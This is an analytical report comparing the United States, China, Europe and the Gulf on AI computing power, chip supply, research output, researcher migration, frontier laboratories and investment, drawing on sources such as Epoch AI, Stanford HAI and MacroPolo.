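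H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they depend on a chip's rated speed and ignore its memory and its connections to other chips, both of which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, but warns that the ratings may not reflect real-world performance. Including memory and connections can change the results considerably. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, on an index that also considers these two factors, grew 4.6-fold.

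### The white paper that puts China first

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025), an economic simulation from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, reports that China has 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States has 31%. It attributes the 39% figure to a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

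It isn't clear what year these shares are for. Qian and Liu date the white paper to 2024, but the link in their references leads to the 2021 edition of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. If the shares are that old, they are almost useless as a guide to the present. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. At that rate, the chips in place at the end of 2022 made up only about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025.

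A newer official figure is also hard to reconcile with 39%. China's National Data Administration put the country's intelligent computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from CCPIT, the state trade-promotion council. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about two petaflops at 8-bit precision and one at 16-bit, so the total equals roughly 800,000 H100s if officials counted 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. That is 4% or 8% of 20 million H100s. The administration ranked China second globally.

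Precision matters just as much in other Chinese totals. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports a state target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025. This target isn't directly comparable with the official total of 1,590 exaflops, because it is for 32-bit operations, which take much more work, and covers national capacity in general, not just intelligent computing. Totals for intelligent computing alone also differ. Gu reported a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China would reach 1,037 exaflops in 2025, about a third less than the official figure.

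### The American share

The two figures for the United States are close, at about 75% of known clusters in May 2025 and 72% of the compute delivered between 2022 and October 2026. Their agreement is mildly reassuring because they come from different kinds of evidence. The three-point difference is too small to show that the American share fell.

Both of those shares are measured by location. The American share is probably higher when measured by ownership, because American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. Five of them owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI owned about another 3%.

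Counts of data centres, such as Stanford HAI's 5,427 for the United States, are a much worse measure, because many data centres have few or no AI chips. Qian and Liu use a similar count, with 5,381 American data centres and about 449 Chinese ones, a ratio of 12 to 1, but the ratio in delivered computing power is about 7 to 1. The counts are also inconsistent. According to Hanso, China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, more than the 449 it supposedly has in total.

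Counting data centres doesn't show how much they differ in computing capacity. Horinger in China and Colossus 2 in Tennessee would each add one to their country's total. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's owner, SpaceX, is the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch AI based its Horinger estimate partly on satellite images. It counted a building as running if it was complete and the fans on its cooling towers looked like coloured smears, which suggested they were spinning. It then estimated the computing power from the site's cooling equipment, the chips available and company disclosures. In June 2025 one building was running, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 three were running, with 81,000. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's present size. This comparison is between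 two sites rather than two countries, and Horinger may not be China's largest site.

### Europe, the Gulf and Russia

Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from the 6% to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Even 5% may be too high, because the paper's list of known European sites adds up to only around 2 GW by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 GW at the start of that year and was growing about 2.2-fold annually, so 2 GW would be about 3% of the 66 GW expected by the end. The list leaves out general-purpose data centres that hold some AI chips, and it may miss other sites, so a range of 3% to 5% seems fair. Most of the European capacity is in the Nordic countries.

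The Gulf states have large plans, but there is no reliable figure for their current computing power. The biggest project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and run with several American companies. Its planned capacity equals a sixth of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. But Epoch AI tentatively expects the full campus in 2030, and Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 GW by 2031. All the gigawatt-scale projects it lists for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia total 8.5 GW, or 2.3% of that. Some are at an early stage. The first phase planned by Humain, a Saudi company, has 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100s, or about half of what Horinger has today.

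The Gulf states would not control all of this capacity either. The American developer OpenAI is the intended user of Stargate UAE, a 1 GW part of the Abu Dhabi campus, but a count by location would credit that part to the Emirates.

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for Russia. The customs data leave 18% for everywhere outside the United States and China, including Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and South-East Asia. Europe 2031 does not include Russia in its list of countries outside the three main regions with gigawatt-scale plans. Russia's share is probably very small, though the estimates could easily miss chips that reached it in breach of sanctions.

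### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta owned about a tenth.

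Frontier developers use only part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google and Meta own theirs, but both need a lot of them for recommending content and advertisements, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch AI offers these tentative estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Estimated compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
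| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's total |
| Meta's AI laboratory | probably less than OpenAI |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The exact share is uncertain because chips take time to install. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million made up 11% of that total. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%.

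Five per cent of 20 million is 1 million, so by the ownership count, all Chinese companies together had less AI compute than OpenAI alone. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings them roughly level with OpenAI. By ChinaTalk's count, China had substantially more than OpenAI and about the same as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A country's share therefore shows how much computing power its developers could use, not how much they do use. American developers have been using more of their country's share each year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing that much faster than the rest, they would have 40% after two and a half years. Americans own most of the computing power that frontier developers don't yet use, so OpenAI and Anthropic can expand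 for some time by outbidding other customers. Chinese developers have much less available to expand into.

### Dependence on Taiwan

The American lead in computing power depends on factories that are mostly abroad. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but have other companies make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*.

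The leading AI chips depend on TSMC for two manufacturing steps. TSMC first makes the processors on silicon wafers, using its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. It then mounts several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory in a single package, a step known as CoWoS. A shortage at either stage limits the number of finished chips.

If TSMC stopped making chips, those already installed would keep running, but the world's computing power would grow much more slowly. It tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of what was in place at the end of that year was less than a year old.

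China also depends on TSMC, which made the Nvidia chips it has bought. But its newer AI chips increasingly come from Huawei, which relies on less advanced manufacturing processes. A halt at TSMC would therefore probably slow the growth of computing power more in the United States than in China, and China's share would rise even if it built no more than it would have otherwise.

But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the US economy. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled shocks including one in Taiwan. So a crisis over Taiwan could narrow the gap in AI computing power while doing more damage to China's economy than to America's.

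### Is electricity the limit?

In 2026, the supply of chips limited AI computing more than the supply of electricity did. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that chip production had become a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing. New chip factories take years to build. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people expect this to decide who can build more data centres, but spare electricity can't make up for missing chips.

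Cheap power helps China use inefficient chips. If its hardware needs two and a half times as much electricity for the same work, a large grid makes it easier to supply the extra power. Horinger is likely to become less efficient as it grows. A building due in early 2028 would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kilowatts each, compared with 2.1 today. But the number of chips Huawei can supply still limits China's computing power, and Epoch AI expects memory shortages and the weaker performance of each chip to keep that number low.

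Electricity may become the limit by the end of the decade. In Europe 2031's default scenario, the United States holds a bit less than 70% of the world's 370 GW of computing capacity in 2031, or around 255 GW, up from a little over 20 GW at the start of 2026. China would go from between 3 and 4 GW to about 55 GW. The United States would need more than four times as much new power as China, from a smaller grid. These projections are based on chip supply and announced projects, so they assume that enough electricity will be available.

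American companies are already looking beyond their usual electricity suppliers. Semafor's *China's green energy exports to US grow* reports that Chevron agreed to sell Microsoft electricity for a very large data centre in Texas, as technology companies turn to natural gas. It also reports that American imports of Chinese batteries and green-energy equipment are growing strongly, so China is supplying some of the hardware for the American expansion.

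Predictions that electricity will put China ahead remain speculative. One commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks that China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030. That would require the United States to run into power shortages that China avoids. China would also have to learn to make the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes at present. Without those machines or a substitute, China could have plenty of electricity but too few good chips.

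## Where is the research done, and where do the researchers work?

China publishes more AI papers than any other country and receives about three-quarters of the world's AI patents. The United States has long had the largest share of top AI researchers, many of whom earned their first degree in China, but more Chinese graduates now stay there. At NeurIPS, perhaps the field's leading conference, 42% of authors in 2022 were at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. By 2025 China's share had reached about 37%.

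### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI takes its publication figures from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. It found about 258,000 English-language AI papers for 2024. As with models, each paper counts once for every country where an author works.

| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% |
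| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | – |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 4.2% |

OpenAlex lists no country for 39% of the papers, so all the shares of papers are too low. If the missing papers divide like the rest, China's share is about 29%, Europe's 18% and America's 12%, just behind India's. America's share fell by three percentage points in 2024, when the number of papers without a country jumped. Its share of citations barely moved, so much of that fall is probably due to missing data. The English-only rule understates China's output, because it leaves out anything Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

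American and European papers attract more citations on average than Chinese ones. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.7 for the United States, 1.8 for Europe and 1.2 for China, so the average Chinese paper drew about a third fewer citations. Citations are only a rough guide to quality. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* points out that survey papers collect them easily and that some researchers trade them in "citation cartels". It adds that counts based on citations tend to favour China, especially when they cover very large numbers of papers.

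Of the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the United States had 64 in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024, while China had 33, 34, 34 and 41. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of those have mainland co-authors, so China and Hong Kong together had between 41 and 56 and may already have been ahead of the United States. There is no total for Europe, but the United Kingdom had nine papers, Germany eight and Switzerland seven. The 2024 list may still change, since its papers have had the least time to gather citations.

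### What papers and patents leave out

Companies accounted for 11.5% of AI papers with a known institution in 2024, but they made 92% of the notable models of 2025. Industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and only six in 2024.

The leading American laboratories probably now keep more of their methods to themselves, since company research is unlikely to have got that much worse in two years. Unpublished discoveries don't add to a country's paper count. DeepSeek, by contrast, has published papers on its main models, so paper counts probably understate American frontier research more than Chinese frontier research.

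Patents are even weaker evidence. Most AI patents cover inventions unrelated to frontier models. Stanford HAI's examples include a Chinese patent on sharing out computing resources in a cluster and an American one on mapping hazards near infrastructure. Denmark's AI patents are mostly about energy and wind turbines. Luxembourg ranks second in the world for AI patents per head, ahead of China and the United States, although it isn't a serious contender in frontier AI. A patent also makes the invention public, so a laboratory with a valuable training method has a good reason not to apply for one.

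Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 35% of European and 44% of Chinese ones. This suggests that American patents are more influential, though patents mostly cite others from their own country and citation habits vary. American patents also receive 52% of all citations of AI patents, despite making up only 12% of new grants. That gap overstates American influence, because older patents have had longer to collect citations and America's share of new patents was 43% in 2015.

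### How to count researchers

A researcher's "country" can mean several things. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford might work in California for the Chinese company Tencent. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, would record this person's origin as China, graduate school as the United States, workplace as the United States and employer's headquarters as China. It uses the country of the first degree as a stand-in for nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American. It collects these details from LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources.

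Counts of AI researchers also depend on whom they include. MacroPolo counts only authors who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki, which finds people through their papers, datasets and models. Zeki lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Stanford HAI concludes that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the data cannot support that because Zeki doesn't cover China. The research-data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

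### NeurIPS authors since 2019

MacroPolo (2019) began its series with NeurIPS 2018, where Chinese-born researchers did only about 9% of the most elite work. It then drew a random sample of 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) sampled 186 papers with 867 authors from the 2022 conference. City AM reports more recent figures from The Economist, for 2025.

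| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working or studying in China | Working or studying in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (MacroPolo) | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 (MacroPolo) | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 (The Economist) | about 50% | about 37% | – |

Both countries' shares moved by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, which is too big a change to be chance. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 points at 95% confidence, and the standard formula for 186 papers, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 186), gives almost the same figure. The formula treats each paper as one observation, which is sensible because co-authors often work in the same place. The margin for a change between two such samples is √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points.

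The American contribution to NeurIPS grew by about a third between 2019 and 2022, even though its share fell from 59% to 42%, because the conference accepted 1.87 times as many papers (2,671, up from 1,428). By the same calculation, China's contribution grew almost fivefold.

The United States also did better among top researchers. MacroPolo traced all 955 authors whose papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2022, roughly the top 2%, and many more of them worked in the United States than in any other country.

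NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) checked every accepted paper for *From Beijing to San Francisco* and found that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. They name Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. They count each affiliation on a paper, so a professor who also works for a company adds one to both the university's count and the company's. MacroPolo's ranking of institutions divides each paper equally among its authors, which gives less credit for a small part in a large project.

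### More Chinese graduates stay in China

MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers accepted to NeurIPS over the previous decade were working outside China, mostly in the United States.

More have stayed in China since 2019. In that year's sample, 37% of people with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions and 56% at American ones. For 2022, the shares in the table imply that at most 60% (28 ÷ 47) were at Chinese institutions. The actual figure was probably close to that, since the same calculation for 2019 gives 38%, compared with the actual 37%. By 2025 it was nearly 70%, according to City AM, and about three-fifths of China's graduates had gone on to further study there. City AM calls the 70% more than double the 2019 share, which doesn't fit MacroPolo's 37%, so The Economist may have counted 2019 differently.

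Students account for some of this growth. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are students, compared with around 30% in the West, and many could still move abroad.

Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

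The United States is keeping the Chinese researchers it has, but fewer new ones seem to be coming. Sheehan and Zhuang point to long student visa delays starting in 2018 and to a climate of suspicion. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan and Zhuang also point to better jobs in China, where many more people can work at the forefront of AI than could ten years ago.

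American institutions depend heavily on researchers educated in China. In 2022, 38% of their top AI researchers had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures cited by KrASIA. Americans made up about 37%.

### Has migration to the United States fallen by 89%?

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's summary, describes this as a slowing flow of experts into the country. But the chart beside both claims shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures.

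The chart shows 26.0 for the United States in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. The figures are almost certainly monthly counts of people averaged over a year, because those for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022. The falls of 89% since 2017 and 80% since 2024 imply monthly averages of about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024.

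A net figure can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only modestly. Suppose 500 people arrived each month in 2017 and 264 left, a net gain of 236. If 395 now arrive and 369 leave, the net gain is 26, a fall of 89%, even though arrivals have fallen by only 21%. Without separate figures for arrivals and departures, we can't tell how much harder it has become for the United States to attract people.

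India probably accounts for a good part of the fall. It used to lose far more researchers than it gained, but by 2025 its net loss had shrunk to about 200. In MacroPolo's data, the share of Indian researchers who stayed at home had already risen from almost none in 2019 to a fifth in 2022. Top researchers in general have also become less mobile. In 2022, 42% worked outside their home country, down from 55% in 2019. Immigration policy and the job market may also have played a part.

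Some of the drop in the last year could be an artefact, because Zeki finds people through what they produce, and someone who moved late in 2025 might not show up until they publish from a new address. The data are also a poor guide to movement between the United States and China, because Zeki doesn't track people in China. Russia isn't among the 21 countries in the chart, so the chart doesn't show emigration from there either.

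### Europe's gains and losses

Ten European countries in Zeki's data, including the United Kingdom, together have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors, three-quarters of the American total. Switzerland has 110 per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world, compared with 65 in the United States. A general shortage of AI researchers therefore doesn't explain why Europe produced only two notable models in 2025.

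Europe was not losing people overall in 2025 either. At an annual rate, the ten countries together gained about 50 people, which is close to zero. The United Kingdom gained 62, Spain 31 and Denmark 25, while Germany lost 29, the Netherlands 22 and Finland 13. These numbers are small, and a star researcher counts the same as a junior engineer.

Europe has fared worse among top researchers. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 17% of the authors came from continental Europe, but only 10% worked at institutions there. That gap reflects moves over whole careers, so a year of balanced migration would hardly change it. By 2022, the shares working in continental Europe and in the United Kingdom had both risen slightly.

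### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers?

Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than that of any other Chinese frontier developer. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on its first five papers. OpenAlex had institutional histories for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American institution at some point, most for just one year.

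In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. It found that 145 of the 271 with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. So Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates when it says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's model.

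The 53.5% is imprecise because 85 authors have no known affiliation. Depending on where they had been, the true share could be from 41% to 65%. The upper half is more likely, because authors without affiliations in the first study had published very little, so they were probably junior staff with little time abroad.

Some profiles may also combine different people, because OpenAlex builds them from publication records and many people share the same Chinese name. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Amgen, a fuel-cell company and Boston Children's Hospital. Some of these affiliations probably belong to other people with the same names. If so, the study overstates how many of DeepSeek's staff have worked abroad. It may also overstate how accomplished the group with American experience is, since a merged profile adds together two people's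 citations. But the study also misses people who studied in America without publishing there, which makes American experience look less common than it is.

About a quarter of the people named on DeepSeek's V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance rather than in research. The 31 people named on all seven papers are a better guide to the technical core, and only ten of them have been exclusively at Chinese institutions. Foreign experience seems more common in this core group than in the company as a whole, unless mistaken identities account for the difference.

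### The people who build frontier models

Talent trackers reveal little about the few hundred people who do most to build frontier models. MacroPolo's 2022 sample covered 7% of the papers at NeurIPS. Even if 300 of these people had each published one paper there, the sample would have included only about 21 of them, too few to compare countries. The actual number would have been lower, since many of them work for companies that publish little.

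Citation records don't identify them either. Zegart and Johnston found a median of only 338 citations among the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, which describes the model's safety testing, and 249 among DeepSeek's authors.

When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory, eight of 12 new recruits (67%) had graduated from universities in mainland China, according to a column on Magzter. That compares with 38% of top researchers at American institutions generally, but the 12 are included here because their hiring made the news, so they aren't a representative sample.

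One person can matter far more than the averages suggest. Yang Zhilin was one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who went back to China, and his departure lowered the American retention rate by one percentage point. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, he returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.

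## Which companies and cities build the leading models?

The leading American laboratories are nearly all in the San Francisco Bay Area, within roughly an hour's drive of one another. The main Chinese ones are more spread out, in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Beijing is nearly 2,000 km from Shenzhen. Elsewhere, the best-known centres are London, home of Google DeepMind, and Paris, home of Mistral.

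| Developer | Headquarters | Latest leading model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Gemini 4 series | October to November |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Muse Spark 1.3 | by 7 September |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Palo Alto, California | Grok 4.8 | November, limited trial |
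| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Kimi K3.1 Pro | by 16 November |
| Z.ai | Beijing | GLM-5.4 | November |
| ByteDance | Beijing | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | by March |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen4-Max | 16 November |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | V4.1-Flash | September |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | M4 | 3 December |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Hunyuan 4 | by 16 November |

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) takes its dates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba from the companies themselves. Google's row lists a whole series because it isn't clear which version is best. Carbon costs more than Neon, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) links to a later test in which Neon scored slightly higher. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists GLM-5.4 among November's releases, and Bloomberg's *Alibaba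 unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions the Moonshot and Tencent models. The only evidence for Grok 4.8 is a Japanese news digest, HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. ByteDance has probably released a better model since March.

SpaceXAI's address is also debatable. xAI's offices were in Palo Alto, but its owner, SpaceX, has its headquarters in Texas.

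### Where the chips are

SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres are in the Memphis area of Tennessee, nearly 3,000 km from Palo Alto. OpenAI's first Stargate data centre is in Abilene, Texas, more than 2,000 km from San Francisco. Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

Companies can put their data centres far from their offices because a researcher can start a training run from anywhere. A command takes a few hundredths of a second to travel from California to Tennessee, too short a delay to notice. But the chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so they need to be close to each other. They also need land and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to find in Abilene than in San Francisco. China has the same split. Huawei is in Shenzhen, and its Horinger data centre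 is about 2,000 km away in Inner Mongolia.

Investment figures reflect where AI companies are based rather than where their chips are. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $218 billion in California, $5 billion in Texas and $302 million in Tennessee. The Tennessee figure would cover a very small part of the cost of the Colossus 2 data center there, so some of California's money probably paid for chips in other states.

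### Why the work clusters

Economists have studied this question for the technology industry, but less for AI laboratories. The most common explanation is that skilled people change jobs more easily when many employers are nearby, and take what they know with them. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, a 2006 paper by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in California were similar to Silicon Valley's. The paper suggested that the higher rates were partly due to California courts not enforcing agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

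Moving to a cluster also seems to make people more productive. Enrico Moretti's 2021 paper, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that inventors produced more and better patents after moving to a city with more inventors in their field. Patents are a poor measure of frontier AI work, so the size of the effect may be different there, but the same mechanism probably applies.

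People in AI canRchange companies or start new ones without leaving the Bay Area. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025. That July, Google hired key staff from the coding company Windsurf and paid $2.4 billion to license some of its technology.

Venture capital reinforces this geographic concentration. California received 76% of American private AI investment in 2025, and a researcher who wants to start a company there can meet most of the likely investors in a week. But investors also go where researchers already are, so we can't tell from this figure whether the investors or the researchers came first.

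AI laboratories don't need to be near their cloud suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and OpenAI, are both in the Seattle area, but these partnerships let a laboratory rent chips it could not afford to buy, wherever its staff are. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Some cloud companies also receive a share of the laboratories' revenue. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google.

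In China, universities have a more direct role. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also earned his first degree. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and started the company from his hedge fund there. Chinese law lets companies keep senior staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, so clusters can form without California's looser rules on changing jobs.

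Chinese local governments also compete for AI companies, often by investing in them. In March 2025, state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai, a Beijing company, presumably hoping to bring some of its jobs to their cities. This competition may be one reason China has several AI cities while the United States has one dominant region.

### Private investment and the Chinese state

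Stanford HAI reports private investment in AI in 2025 of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, based on data from the company Quid. These totals cover venture capital and similar private deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 14% of the American total, and Anthropic's $13 billion round was larger than China's total.

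The Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds, which national and local authorities set up to earn a return while steering money towards industries they favour. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Adding the $184 billion to China's private investment since 2013 cuts the ratio of American to Chinese investment over that longer period from 5.7 to about 2.4. The correction is rough because the dates don't match exactly.

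State money can't close the gap for 2025, however. If guidance funds had invested all $184 billion in the ten years to 2023 and kept up that pace, they would have added about $18 billion in 2025, and the ratio would still be 9 to 1. To close the gap, they would have had to invest $273 billion in a single year, about 50% more than they had put into AI in the previous 24 years. China announced a $138 billion state venture fund in March 2025, but it also covers other technologies.

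Quid's method also leaves out companies that fund themselves. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, so one of China's best laboratories added nothing to the 2025 total. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund models from their other businesses, as can Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The American companies almost certainly spend much more, given how many more chips they own. Including all corporate spending would raise both countries' totals and might not improve China's relative position.

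DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. The total, about $22 billion, is nearly twice what all of China's AI companies raised privately in 2025. Reports of the October round vary, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) gives a range of $12 billion to $15 billion.

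### What the companies earn

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts income from consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, and licences, as well as indirect income through cloud services and advertising. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

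The 10% is hard to check against the companies' own figures. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A tenth of that is $10.5 billion. Yet Alibaba alone reported $2.67 billion of "AI-related product revenue" for the third quarter, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. At that rate, Alibaba would make nearly $10.7 billion a year, which would leave nothing for the other five. Alibaba most likely counts products that Epoch AI doesn't, though Epoch AI's estimate may also use earlier figures.

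Prices explain part of the revenue gap. A million input tokens and a million output tokens cost $48 in total with Claude Fable 5.2 and $6 with Qwen4-Max, so Alibaba has to sell eight times as many tokens to earn the same amount. A tenth of the revenue could therefore correspond to a much larger share of usage.

Revenue still matters because it pays for chips and attracts investors. But The Decoder reports that the two American leaders spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn, mostly because of training costs. For now, their lead depends on investors continuing to cover the difference.

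### A few leaders or many rivals?

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the American frontier is mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Even if one or two of them fail, China stays in the race, and it's hard to predict where the next strong model will come from.

Chinese companies known for other products are also building language models. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and it was among OpenRouter's three most-used models by the end of the month. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building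 language models from scratch. Apple, however, agreed in January 2026 to base its future models on Google's Gemini, according to *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026). Chinese companies have more reason to build their own, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

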